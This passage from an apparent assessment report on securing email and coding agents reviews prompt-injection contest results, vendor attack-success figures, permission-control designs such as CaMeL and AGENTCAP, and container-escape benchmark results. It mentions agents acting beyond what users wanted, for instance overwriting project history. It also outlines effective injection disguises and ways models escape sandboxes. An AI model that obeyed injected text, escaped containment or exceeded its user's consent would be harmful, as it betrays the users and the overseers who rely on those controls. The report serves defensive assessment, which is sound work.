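For an attack to count, the agent usually had to take the harmful action, which a program checked, and give no sign in its final answer that anything was wrong, which a language model graded. The second condition makes the contest more realistic, because users tend to read the answer and skip the log, but it also lowers the reported success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, but its official rate is about half that because its answers often revealed the attack. The official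 rate therefore leaves out attacks that can still do harm, such as a payment that the company learns about only after the money has left its account.

After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded (3.2%). Every model failed at least some of the time.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | About 12,000 | About 19,600 |
| Successful attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
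| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 (35%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |

The last two rows come from the same data. (Four of the 41 scenarios belonged to a trial round that the researchers left out.) A vendor could truthfully advertise that Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attacks, while a critic could truthfully say that attackers broke it in a third of the scenarios. The figures also show the clustering described above. If the 12,000 attempts had been independent and evenly spread, a 0.5% success rate should have produced a success in about 80% of the scenarios. Part of the gap arises because participants weren't spread evenly, but some scenarios were evidently much harder than others.

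The researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A test made of attacks collected from weak models will therefore make a strong model look more secure than it is. One template, which presents the situation as a simulation, worked with only small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

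There is only weak evidence that smarter models resist prompt injection better. Across all 13 models, the correlation between scores on a hard science exam and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be chance, although larger models did do better within the Claude family. INFUSE also found no consistent trend: attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4, and only 8.4% against the small GPT-5 Nano. Dziemian and colleagues think the training recipe matters more than raw ability. But training aimed at injection isn't enough either. They group Meta's SecAlign-70B, a model in the contest that has such training, with the open models that were generally less robust.

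They describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable a model is within a single turn, because real attackers rarely see the user's conversation. That seems too strong, since many of the attempts were early drafts or came from beginners, which lowers the rate without making the model any safer against an expert. Successes also kept growing roughly in line with attempts, so the participants hadn't run out of ideas when the contest ended.

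Gray Swan has repeated the contest since. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also mentions a three-week bug bounty, co-sponsored by Reflection, for attacks on complete agent products with their real harnesses. Such a test would be closer to what an assessor needs, because a product's harness may block an action the model attempts.

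### Tencent's test of DeepSeek Harness

In August 2026, security researchers at Tencent Zhuque Lab tested DeepSeek Harness. It is open-source software for building agents, and its makers still label it a preview for developers. *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* describes 14,560 runs with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash and no extra protection switched on. The test used the real agent loop, but the tools for sensitive actions, such as sending mail or transferring money, only recorded the agent's calls.

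The runs covered every combination of 16 kinds of content that could carry the attack, two formats (plain text or an actual file), 35 goals and 13 ways of wording the attack. Each combination ran once, so the test can't measure the effect of repeating an attack.

| Measure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Attack fully succeeded, judged by fixed rules | 5.6% |
| Attack fully succeeded, judged by a language model | 5.3% |
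| At least a partial effect, judged by a language model | 12.6% |
| Agent called a sensitive tool | 4.4% |

The overall rate of about 5% combines very different results for two kinds of goals. For three of the 35 goals, the agent only had to repeat a marker phrase in its answer, and it did so in 35.7% of runs. The other 32 required it to use a sensitive tool, and there the attacks succeeded in 2.5% of runs. More than half of the full successes thus came from three goals that involved no action. A tester could double or halve the overall rate by changing the mix of goals. For the email assistant, the 2.5% rate is more relevant, although a false sentence in a reply to a customer could also do damage.

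Instructions in hidden characters never worked when the testers supplied them as plain text, but they worked in 25.5% of runs when the agent opened them as a file (by the fixed rules). The harness converts a file into text before the model sees it, and that conversion can expose or remove an attack. Testing the email assistant by pasting text into a chat window would miss this effect. Attacks through skills also worked, with success rates of 14.3% as text and 16.0% as files.

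The wording of an attack also affected how often it succeeded. Attacks that stated their goal plainly succeeded in about 6% of runs. The most effective of the 12 disguises, which presented the attacker's goal as the last step of a job already under way, succeeded in 17%. Some disguises succeeded less often than the plain wording.

Tencent publishes the testing tool and used the article to announce a new feature of it, so it had a reason to find problems, but it didn't inflate them much. The attacks were chosen in advance and not adapted to DeepSeek Harness. Given CAISI's experience, it would be unwise to assume that an attacker could do no better than 2.5%.

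### What the model makers report

AI developers now publish prompt injection results in their system cards, and the recent numbers are much lower than those from 2025. VentureBeat and The Decoder report several of Anthropic's results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's August 2026 update.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
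| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, safeguards off | 31.5% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, safeguards on | 0.5% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 2.8% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's direct attacks | About 0.05% of attempts |
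| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% of attempts |

The success rates in the table, 2.0% for Opus 5 and 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that Opus 5 is about twice as hard to hijack. Anthropic's figure allows 15 attempts, while OpenAI's is an average over single attempts. If an attacker got 15 tries at GPT-5.6 Sol without learning from them, the success rate would be somewhere between 3.77% (if the model always fails in the same scenarios) and 44% (if the attempts are independent). Allowing for this could widen the gap in Opus 5's favor, but the attacks were also different. OpenAI's direct attacks came from GPT-Red, an AI model it trained to find successful ones, while Gray Swan's benchmark has its own scenarios. Nobody has published results for GPT-Red against Opus 5 in the same test.

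The table allows comparisons only between results from the same test. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 and slightly better than Fable 5, even though Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes Fable 5 as at least as capable overall. This is another sign that resistance to injection doesn't simply follow from capability.

The success rate of attacks depends heavily on the agent's setup. In the two Opus 4.8 rows for the browser agent, safeguards cut the rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, so a company that builds its own agent on the same model without them may see a rate closer to 31.5%. Safeguards helped less in the February test of Opus 4.6, where they lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without any safeguards.

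Extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before acting, can make the model more or less resistant to attack. VentureBeat reports that, with safeguards on, Opus 4.8's rate fell from 0.5% to zero when Anthropic turned extended thinking off. In Gray Swan's reruns, however, a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2 with thinking did better than the one without (30% against 35%). An assessor should therefore test the settings the product uses.

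Finding no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios also has limits as evidence. If the scenarios were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. They aren't a random sample, because a tester picked them, and the next attacker may try something else.

The figures in the table shouldn't be applied to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026, because these models are newer than every model listed there. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the model's system card, lists a section on prompt injection in agents. A buyer should look for the figure for the exact model and check the number of attack attempts and the safeguards used before comparing it with other figures.

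*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used Argon, a model in Google's Gemini 4 family, both as the target and as one of several attackers. The attackers couldn't see the target's reasoning, and all started from the same stored set of strategies. The experiment ranks attackers against one target, so its scores can't be compared with Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Its main finding is that more capable models make better attackers. Argon, for example, was better than weaker models at rewording an attack to avoid arousing suspicion. If that pattern holds, skilled adaptive attacks will become easier to carry out with each generation of models, and an attack success rate measured this year may understate next year's rate even if the product stays the same.

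### Can the model itself solve the problem?

David C predicts that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI said much the same in December 2025. The experiments give this view some support. Adaptive attackers beat nearly every defense that Nasr and colleagues tested, and one attack template worked on nine models from different companies, so the weakness probably lies in something the models share. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers need defenses outside the model. One such defense, CaMeL, uses ordinary software to keep untrusted text from controlling an agent's tool calls.

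Some evidence suggests that agents are becoming more resistant to attack. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou describes an earlier Gray Swan contest in 2025 in which participants broke every agent and collected about 60,000 policy violations. Zou, who works at Gray Swan, is nevertheless generally hopeful and says that recent models are making "incredible progress". When Dziemian and colleagues later reran their collection of attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that improvement may be illusory, because contestants had attacked the older model directly and nobody had yet tailored an attack to the new one.

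Training might also be able to do more than it has so far. Nasr and colleagues recall that image classifiers became meaningfully more robust once researchers generated new attacks during training instead of reusing old ones, but only against the kinds of attack used in training. Researchers could define those kinds precisely for images. The full range of misleading emails is much harder to define, though an automated attacker like GPT-Red might cover a good part of it.

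The two sides partly mean different things by "solve". Models could well become so resistant that most attackers give up, which would be enough for an agent that sorts newsletters. But failed attacks don't guarantee security, because each one shows only that this particular attack failed. If a company gave the email assistant to 1,000 employees and an attacker tried each mailbox 15 times, about 20 mailboxes would leak at Opus 5's benchmark rate of 2.0%. The real number could be far lower, since the benchmark uses strong attacks and someone might notice 15,000 suspicious emails, but a single leaked mailbox can be a serious breach.

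Zou also co-wrote the contest paper that calls for defenses outside the model. A company can choose the most resistant model available and still set the assistant's permissions on the assumption that some email will eventually fool it.

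## Policy designs and usage records: permission control

A permission check decides whether a tool call that the model has requested may go ahead. For the email assistant, it has to settle four questions:

- **Whose authority does the call use?** The assistant may act with all of the employee's rights or with a narrower identity of its own.
- **Which tools and data may it touch?** Answering a supplier requires the mailbox and a folder of schedules, but not every file the employee can open.
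- **For which task, and for how long?** Permission to send one reply shouldn't still be valid the next day.
- **Who approves exceptions?** Someone has to decide what happens when the assistant wants to write to an address it has never used.

### The confused deputy

Suppose a supplier's email contains planted instructions to send the company's price list, and the assistant sends it. The assistant has used its own right to read the file on behalf of a supplier who had no such right, which makes it a confused deputy. Norm Hardy described this problem in a 1988 paper.

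Companies usually control access by role, so that everyone in sales, for example, may read price lists and send email. This doesn't stop the attack, because the assistant works for someone in sales and both of its actions are allowed. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) point out in *AGENTCAP* that planted text doesn't need to get past an access check when it can redirect an agent that has already passed. Checking who sent each request doesn't help either, because an injected instruction and a real one reach the tool under the same identity (*aiAuthZ*, 2026).

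Giving an agent its own identity makes its rights easier to narrow or revoke, but doesn't determine whether a particular payment is allowed. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) proposes a signed "passport" that lists the agent's permitted tools and its limits, such as $5,000 per payment. Software outside the model checks the passport before every tool call.

Uchibeke tested this in a public contest where participants tried to talk a banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under the strictest one. But the strictest policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so it would have blocked every legitimate payment too. Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the system, didn't measure how many real tasks the agent could complete.

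### CaMeL: a plan that untrusted text can't change

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on his own earlier proposal to split the agent between two models. If the employee asks the email assistant to send a supplier the delivery date for their latest order, CaMeL works like this:

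1. A "privileged" model reads the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails or files. It writes a plan as a short program: fetch the supplier's latest email, find the order number, look up the date, send the reply.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the supplier's email as a variable that the privileged model never sees.
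3. To find the order number, the interpreter passes the email to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels, so an order number taken from an untrusted email is also untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels on the arguments. It might allow an email only to a trusted address, and otherwise refuse or ask the employee.

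The labels fix a weakness in Willison's original design. If the quarantined model has to find the recipient's address in a document, an attacker who can edit the document can substitute their own address. The plan stays the same, but the file goes to the wrong person. The labels mark the address as coming from an untrusted source, so the interpreter can stop the email.

#### What it guarantees

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the plan, so an email can't cause a payment if the plan contains none. The text can still affect which of the plan's branches the program takes, and it can change values. For example, a malicious email could make the quarantined model return the wrong order number, and the supplier would get the wrong date.

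The guarantee is also weak when the user's request lets a document determine what the agent does. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) discusses a task in which the agent has to make whatever payment a file specifies, and the attacker replaces the file. CaMeL's developers consider this case outside what their system can protect against. In another task, the user told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a plan with a branch for every tool. The file's contents could then control which branches ran, and this defeated the separation unless the policies were on.

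The labels can be incomplete. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated untrusted text as trusted once the program had inserted it into a longer string. They also found that secret values could leak through steps that the program skipped or repeated. They had a reason to look for flaws because they offer an alternative system with machine-checked proofs, but others can verify these specific defects.

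Agents that are each secure can be insecure when connected. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents: one read a database of job applicants, one coordinated, and one sent messages. The coordinator put text from the database into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated those instructions as a trusted user request. Text planted in the database could therefore make the messaging agent send the applicants' data to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by passing untrusted values between agents through a separate channel that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read.

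Across five models, attacks on such teams succeeded in 12.9% of test cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with the separate channel. The 0.2% is low partly because the benchmark's attacks weren't designed to exploit the gap between agents.

#### What it costs

CaMeL makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a test of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One of them helped create CaMeL, so they are unlikely to be biased against it. The privileged model has to write a program to handle data it hasn't seen, and stronger models seem to be better at this.

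That loss came from the split between models alone, because the researchers left the policies off. Garby and colleagues measured the effect of the policies by running AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times with each of two models, with and without policies. Without policies, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with one model and 34 of 48 with the other. With policies, it completed 18 of 48 with each. The sample is small, but the drop is probably not due to chance. A real product could recover some of the lost tasks by asking the user to approve refused steps.

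CaMeL's policies seem to have prevented few attacks. Without them, attacks succeeded in 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished, and with them in none of 588. But about two-thirds of the attacks needed a tool that the plan would never have used, so they would have failed even without the policies. An attacker who knew that the assistant used CaMeL would more likely try to change a value, such as a recipient's address, and only the policies protect against that.

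CaMeL also checks its policies one call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that requires every incident ticket to be resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. No single call breaks this rule. The paper's extension of CaMeL checks the whole plan before any tool runs, and sends the plan back to the model for repair if the plan could break a rule.

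### AGENTCAP: fixed rules for each tool call

AGENTCAP, which two researchers at Virginia Tech published in November 2026, lets a single model control the agent but treats each tool call as a request. The model must declare a purpose from a fixed list. A policy engine, which is ordinary software, then checks whether the tool and purpose are allowed, whether the agent has completed any required earlier steps, and whether the call would give it a forbidden combination of permissions. If the call passes every check, the engine issues a signed token, which a separate gateway verifies just before the tool runs. In the sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment.

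An attacker who has hijacked the model can supply an allowed purpose, so the most important check is where the call's arguments came from. The policy can require, for example, that a payment's recipient appear in the user's request or another trusted source. If the address appears only in an email that the agent read, the engine blocks the call. For the email assistant, someone would have to decide whether the sender field of an incoming email counts as trusted. If it doesn't, the assistant can't reply to anyone whose address the employee hasn't supplied.

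Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another injection benchmark. The last column shows the change in completed tasks when there was no attack.

| Test and model | Attack success without AGENTCAP | With AGENTCAP | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | −7.2 points |
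| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | −3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | −2.0 points |

The rules only partly explain the zeros. The same rules let some attacks on GPT-4o through, because the policy left certain arguments or data fields unprotected or because the attacker only wanted the agent to write something. GPT-5.4 apparently resisted those attacks itself. The researchers ran each configuration only once and used no adaptive attacks. They also wrote the policies after reading descriptions of the benchmark's user tasks. A company can't read its employees' future requests, so its own rules would probably fit less well.

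AGENTCAP gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8, falls by 30% after a refused call and recovers slowly after normal ones. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments. Under the published formulas, one refusal lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal calls before it can make payments again. An attacker could exploit this to stop the agent from working, and one badly written rule could have the same effect.

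### Rules written for each task

Fixed rules are harder to write for an agent that does many kinds of work. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a tool that sends money. Using it is appropriate when the user asks for a refund to a customer, but it is theft when the user asks for a summary of their inbox. A fixed rule has to allow the tool in both cases or neither.

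The system, developed mostly at Google, uses a language model to write new rules for each request. That model sees only the request and the tool descriptions, so planted text can't influence it. The rules can depend on earlier steps. For a refund, the agent must first list recent transactions, and may then pay only someone on that list, and only the amount shown. Ordinary software enforces most rules, but a second model judges questions such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document.

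Tiffany and colleagues used an unusually strict security test. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, then checked whether the rules allowed any sequence of tool calls that would reach the attacker's goal. This tests the rules separately from the model's own resistance to attack. On AgentDojo, the rules blocked 93% to 95% of attacks, depending on the model, while a simple list of allowed tools for each task blocked 83% to 87%.

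The gap was much wider on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, where the researchers chose attacks that misuse the tools each task needs. Sapien's rules ruled out 65% of these attacks, compared with 32% for the tool lists. Most of the remaining attacks worked through the content of a file or message the agent was allowed to write, which is hard to judge with a fixed rule. With Sapien's extra checks, AgentDojo tasks took 66 to 144 seconds on average, compared with 12 to 62 seconds without Sapien.

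Rules written for one task also need to end with it. In an experiment in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026), users made two requests in a row. The agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions when the rules from the first request stayed in force, and in 41 when the software wrote new rules for each request. Permissions that last too long are a security risk, and this experiment shows that keeping old rules can also stop the agent from completing a new task.

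### Approval prompts

Many products leave the decision to the user instead. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%. Anthropic argues that many people approve by reflex, a problem known as approval fatigue.

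The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users review requests carefully. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97%. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they do object to some proposals. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of caution.

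The settings users choose are better evidence that permission prompts annoy them. As of June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules in effect allow any command, because they let the agent run whatever Python code it writes. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An assessor who tests only the default settings could therefore miss how people use the product.

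Anthropic also commissioned a controlled study that tested attention more directly. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

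This is much stronger evidence than the approval rate, though it probably overstates the problem because the testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, but people who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt. Even if real users were three times as careful, they would still have approved most of the dangerous commands.

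More attention wouldn't help against text that the user can't see, as in the GitHub assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested.

#### Automatic approval

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews the riskier actions. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the files and web pages the agent has read, so text planted there can't reach it directly. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

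In the study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It did less well on real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 such actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misread the user's consent. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

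Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 5.8% of injection attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in this mode, compared with 19.0% when the agent had full access. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks off, so auto mode had almost nothing to block in this test.

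A classifier is a reasonable replacement for a user who approves everything. Unlike a fixed rule, it can make a different mistake each time, and nobody can list in advance what it will allow. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What an assessor tests

Most permission failures are easy to test for, because the assessor can try something forbidden and see whether it works.

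| Property | Test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Request a tool or folder that the task doesn't need | The software refuses and logs the attempt |
| One-time approval | Approve an action once, then repeat it, and try again in a new session | Each repeat needs new approval |
| Short-lived credentials | Save a token and use it after it expires, or for another action | The service rejects it |
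| Exact approval | Change the recipient, file or script after the user approves it | The approval no longer counts |
| Delegation | Have a second agent request more than the first one may do | The software refuses |
| Lasting rules | Make the harness condense a long conversation, then break a rule set at the start | The rule still applies |

To test a permission check, the assessor should send a forbidden call directly to the software that enforces the rules, as if the model had requested it. If the assessor only plants text in an email and the model ignores it, the check never runs, and the assessor could miss a broken check. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested delegation in AGENTCAP with nine attempts to expand permissions or reuse them in an unrelated session, and the software rejected all nine.

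Exact approval needs particular care because an approval prompt may show only part of what will happen. Approval failed in this way in the OpenClaw flaw, which let scripts change after they were approved. For the email assistant, an approval should cover the recipient, text and attachments together. The China Mobile draft includes similar tests for approvals that expire, but an assessor also needs to run a set of normal tasks and count how many the rules block.

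### Do strict rules make agents useless?

*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a gateway that gives each request a risk score and refuses requests that score above a threshold. At the strictest setting, it stopped 99.9% of adversarial requests but also refused 89.9% of legitimate ones. At the setting the researchers preferred, it stopped 74.6% of adversarial requests and refused 4.7% of legitimate ones.

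The loss in completed tasks also depends on the design and on who measures it. For example, the Progent system has a language model write rules about the arguments of each tool call. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0% in Progent's own evaluation, and task completion fell by 3.1 points. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent on the same benchmark to compare it with AGENTCAP, task completion fell by about 13 points.

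| Design | Test | Loss in completed tasks, no attack | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapien | AgentDojo | 1–5 points | Its developers |
| AGENTCAP | AgentDojo | 3–7 points | Its developers |
| Progent | AgentDojo | 3 points | Its developers |
| Progent | AgentDojo | 13 points | Developers of AGENTCAP |
| List of known payees | AgentDojo banking | 20 points | *aiAuthZ* |
| CaMeL without policies | AssetOpsBench | 22 points | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
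| Adding CaMeL's policies | AgentDojo banking | A further 29–33 points | Garby and colleagues |

The tests used different models and tasks, so the table isn't a ranking, but several designs kept most of the agent's abilities despite their rules. Developers may tune their own system more carefully than a competitor's, so buyers should measure the loss of ability on their own company's tasks.

The average can hide which tasks fail. In the aiAuthZ test, the whole 20-point loss came from one blocked payment to a legitimate payee who wasn't on the list yet. The gateway in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* wrongly blocked five AgentDojo tasks in which the agent had to invite someone whose email address was on a web page. An attacker would also put an address on a web page, so a rule based on the address's source can't separate the two. A company that gets new suppliers every week would regularly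 have legitimate actions blocked.

A person's approval is most useful for these exceptions. If rules handle the routine calls and the email assistant needs approval only before it writes to a new address, the employee might see one prompt a day instead of fifty and would be more likely to read it. None of these studies tested this.

Permission rules work best for narrow tools, such as a payment tool whose recipient and amount software can check. They are harder to apply to Python scripts and shell commands, which can do almost anything. Tiffany and colleagues had to disable a general code-running tool in their Toolathlon tests and restrict the commands available in another tool. A coding agent needs such tools. Permission rules can limit which programs it starts, but only the environment those programs run in can limit what they do after that.

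## Escape tests and incident reports: sandbox isolation

Suppose the email assistant is allowed to run Python to read spreadsheets, and a supplier's attachment causes it to run an attacker's program. The permission rules allow Python, so the damage depends on the sandbox. An assessor needs to know how hard it would be for the program to break out and what it could do without breaking out. A 2026 benchmark measures the difficulty of escape, and two incidents in AI testing environments that summer show why the harm possible without an escape deserves as much attention.

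### Four types of isolation

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs must go through it to get access to files, memory and the network, so a sandbox can confine a program by controlling its requests to the kernel. The four common types of sandbox differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel the agent's code can reach, with the strongest type exposing the least.

| Type | How it confines the agent's code | What could let the code out |
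|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on a process | The code runs as an ordinary program on the host, and the kernel refuses some requests, such as writing outside one folder | A gap in the rules or a flaw in the kernel |
| Container, such as Docker | The code gets its own view of files, processes and the network but shares the host's kernel | A careless setting, or a flaw in the container software or the kernel |
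| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | A separate program handles most of the code's requests and passes only a few to the host's kernel | A flaw in that program, usually combined with another behind it |
| Virtual machine | The code gets a simulated computer with its own kernel | A flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines |

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) notes that the largest AI providers typically use gVisor or small virtual machines called microVMs. Much open-source agent software, including OpenClaw, relies on Docker for speed and compatibility. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises that a standard container is generally not a strong boundary by itself. It recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove privileges the code doesn't need.

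The ranking assumes careful configuration. A container that can control the host's container software provides almost no isolation, and a virtual machine doesn't protect a folder that the user has shared with it. The software that manages the sandbox can also have flaws, like the two in Claw Chain that let sandboxed code read or write files on the host.

### Limits on files, networks and credentials

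If the email assistant's code runs in a virtual machine that holds a copy of the price list and has open internet access, an attacker's program can upload the list without escaping the virtual machine. An assessor therefore has to check what the code can reach from inside the sandbox, whatever the type of sandbox.

File reads and writes need separate tests. Read access determines what can leak, and write access can be just as dangerous because a program outside the sandbox may later run or trust a file the agent has changed.

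Network limits are harder to set. Blocking every connection is simple, but code often needs to download software libraries, so companies tend to approve a few destinations or run an internal service that fetches packages for the code. Each approved destination, and any such service, becomes part of the sandbox's boundary. Even if the assistant's sandbox can reach only the company's mail server, the attacker's program can still try to email the price list.

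Any code that runs in a sandbox can use a credential stored there. On the chatbot platform that Eykholt and colleagues tested, users' code could read certificates stored in the containers. If several agents share a credential, it can also connect sandboxes that are supposed to be separate.

### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand (University of Oxford) and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 to measure whether a model can escape a container with a known weakness. Each test places the agent in a container inside a hardened virtual machine. The researchers put a line of text, called the flag, in a file on the virtual machine outside the container, and the agent succeeds if it submits that text. An agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, so it can't reach real systems.

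The researchers gave the agent a command line, usually with administrator rights inside the container. They told it to escape, but not which weakness to look for. Of the 18 scenarios, four involve the software that coordinates many containers, eight involve the software that runs a single container, and six involve the kernel. Security experts rated their difficulty from 1 to 5. The researchers ran each model five times on each scenario, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per run.

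| Difficulty | Scenarios | Kind of weakness | Success of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | Obvious or well-known mistakes, mostly in configuration | Nearly every run |
| 3 | 7 | Weaknesses that require specific knowledge or several steps | 40% of runs |
| 4–5 | 5 | Complex flaws, some of them in the kernel | None |

The first row follows from the overall rates, 50% for GPT-5 and 49% for Opus 4.5. With no successes on the hardest scenarios and 40% on the middle ones, the models could reach those totals only by escaping almost every time on the easy ones. The result on the easy scenarios is probably the most useful for an assessor, because they resemble mistakes that developers make when they set up an agent in a hurry. During the benchmark's development, models also found four unintended ways out, including default login details that the builders had forgotten to change.

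Smaller models escaped much less often: Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18% of runs and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27%, well below the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but it may also have been less likely to try. In 92% of its failed runs it stopped working before its budget ran out, and it often raised concerns about authorization. A low score can therefore result from a model stopping early, which an attacker might overcome with a different prompt.

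The success rate also rose with the token budget, by roughly the same amount each time the budget grew by a given factor. A sandbox that withstands a short test may therefore fail a longer one. Many runs cost about a dollar, so an attacker could easily afford longer or repeated attempts.

#### Newer models

AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, which summarizes the original results, reports that no model solved the hardest scenarios. This finding was out of date within about two months. Marchand and colleagues updated their paper with results for newer models, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, solved every scenario at least once in five runs.

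The update gives the number of failed runs for each model and how many of those involved a crash. In a crash, the agent broke its own sandbox and could no longer act. The success rates below assume 90 runs per model, as in the original design.

| Model | Failed runs | Failures with a crashed sandbox | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 | 67% |
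| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 | 64% |

All of Mythos Preview's failures were crashes, so its success rate might have been higher in more stable sandboxes. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in a real product it would stop the agent and attract attention. They also raised the budget to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original, so some of the improvement over Opus 4.5 may come from the extra tokens.

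The researchers planted a known weakness in every scenario, and nobody monitored the agent or tried to stop it. Because of this, the results don't show that Mythos Preview can escape from every container. Escapes through the hypervisor were out of scope, so the benchmark provides no evidence about how well virtual machines contain an agent.

Models have also improved since April. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models have solved AISI's hardest hacking exercise, a simulated network with no planted flaw. The exercise doesn't test sandbox escape, but the result suggests that strong models no longer need someone to leave them a known weakness.

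### AISI's own incident

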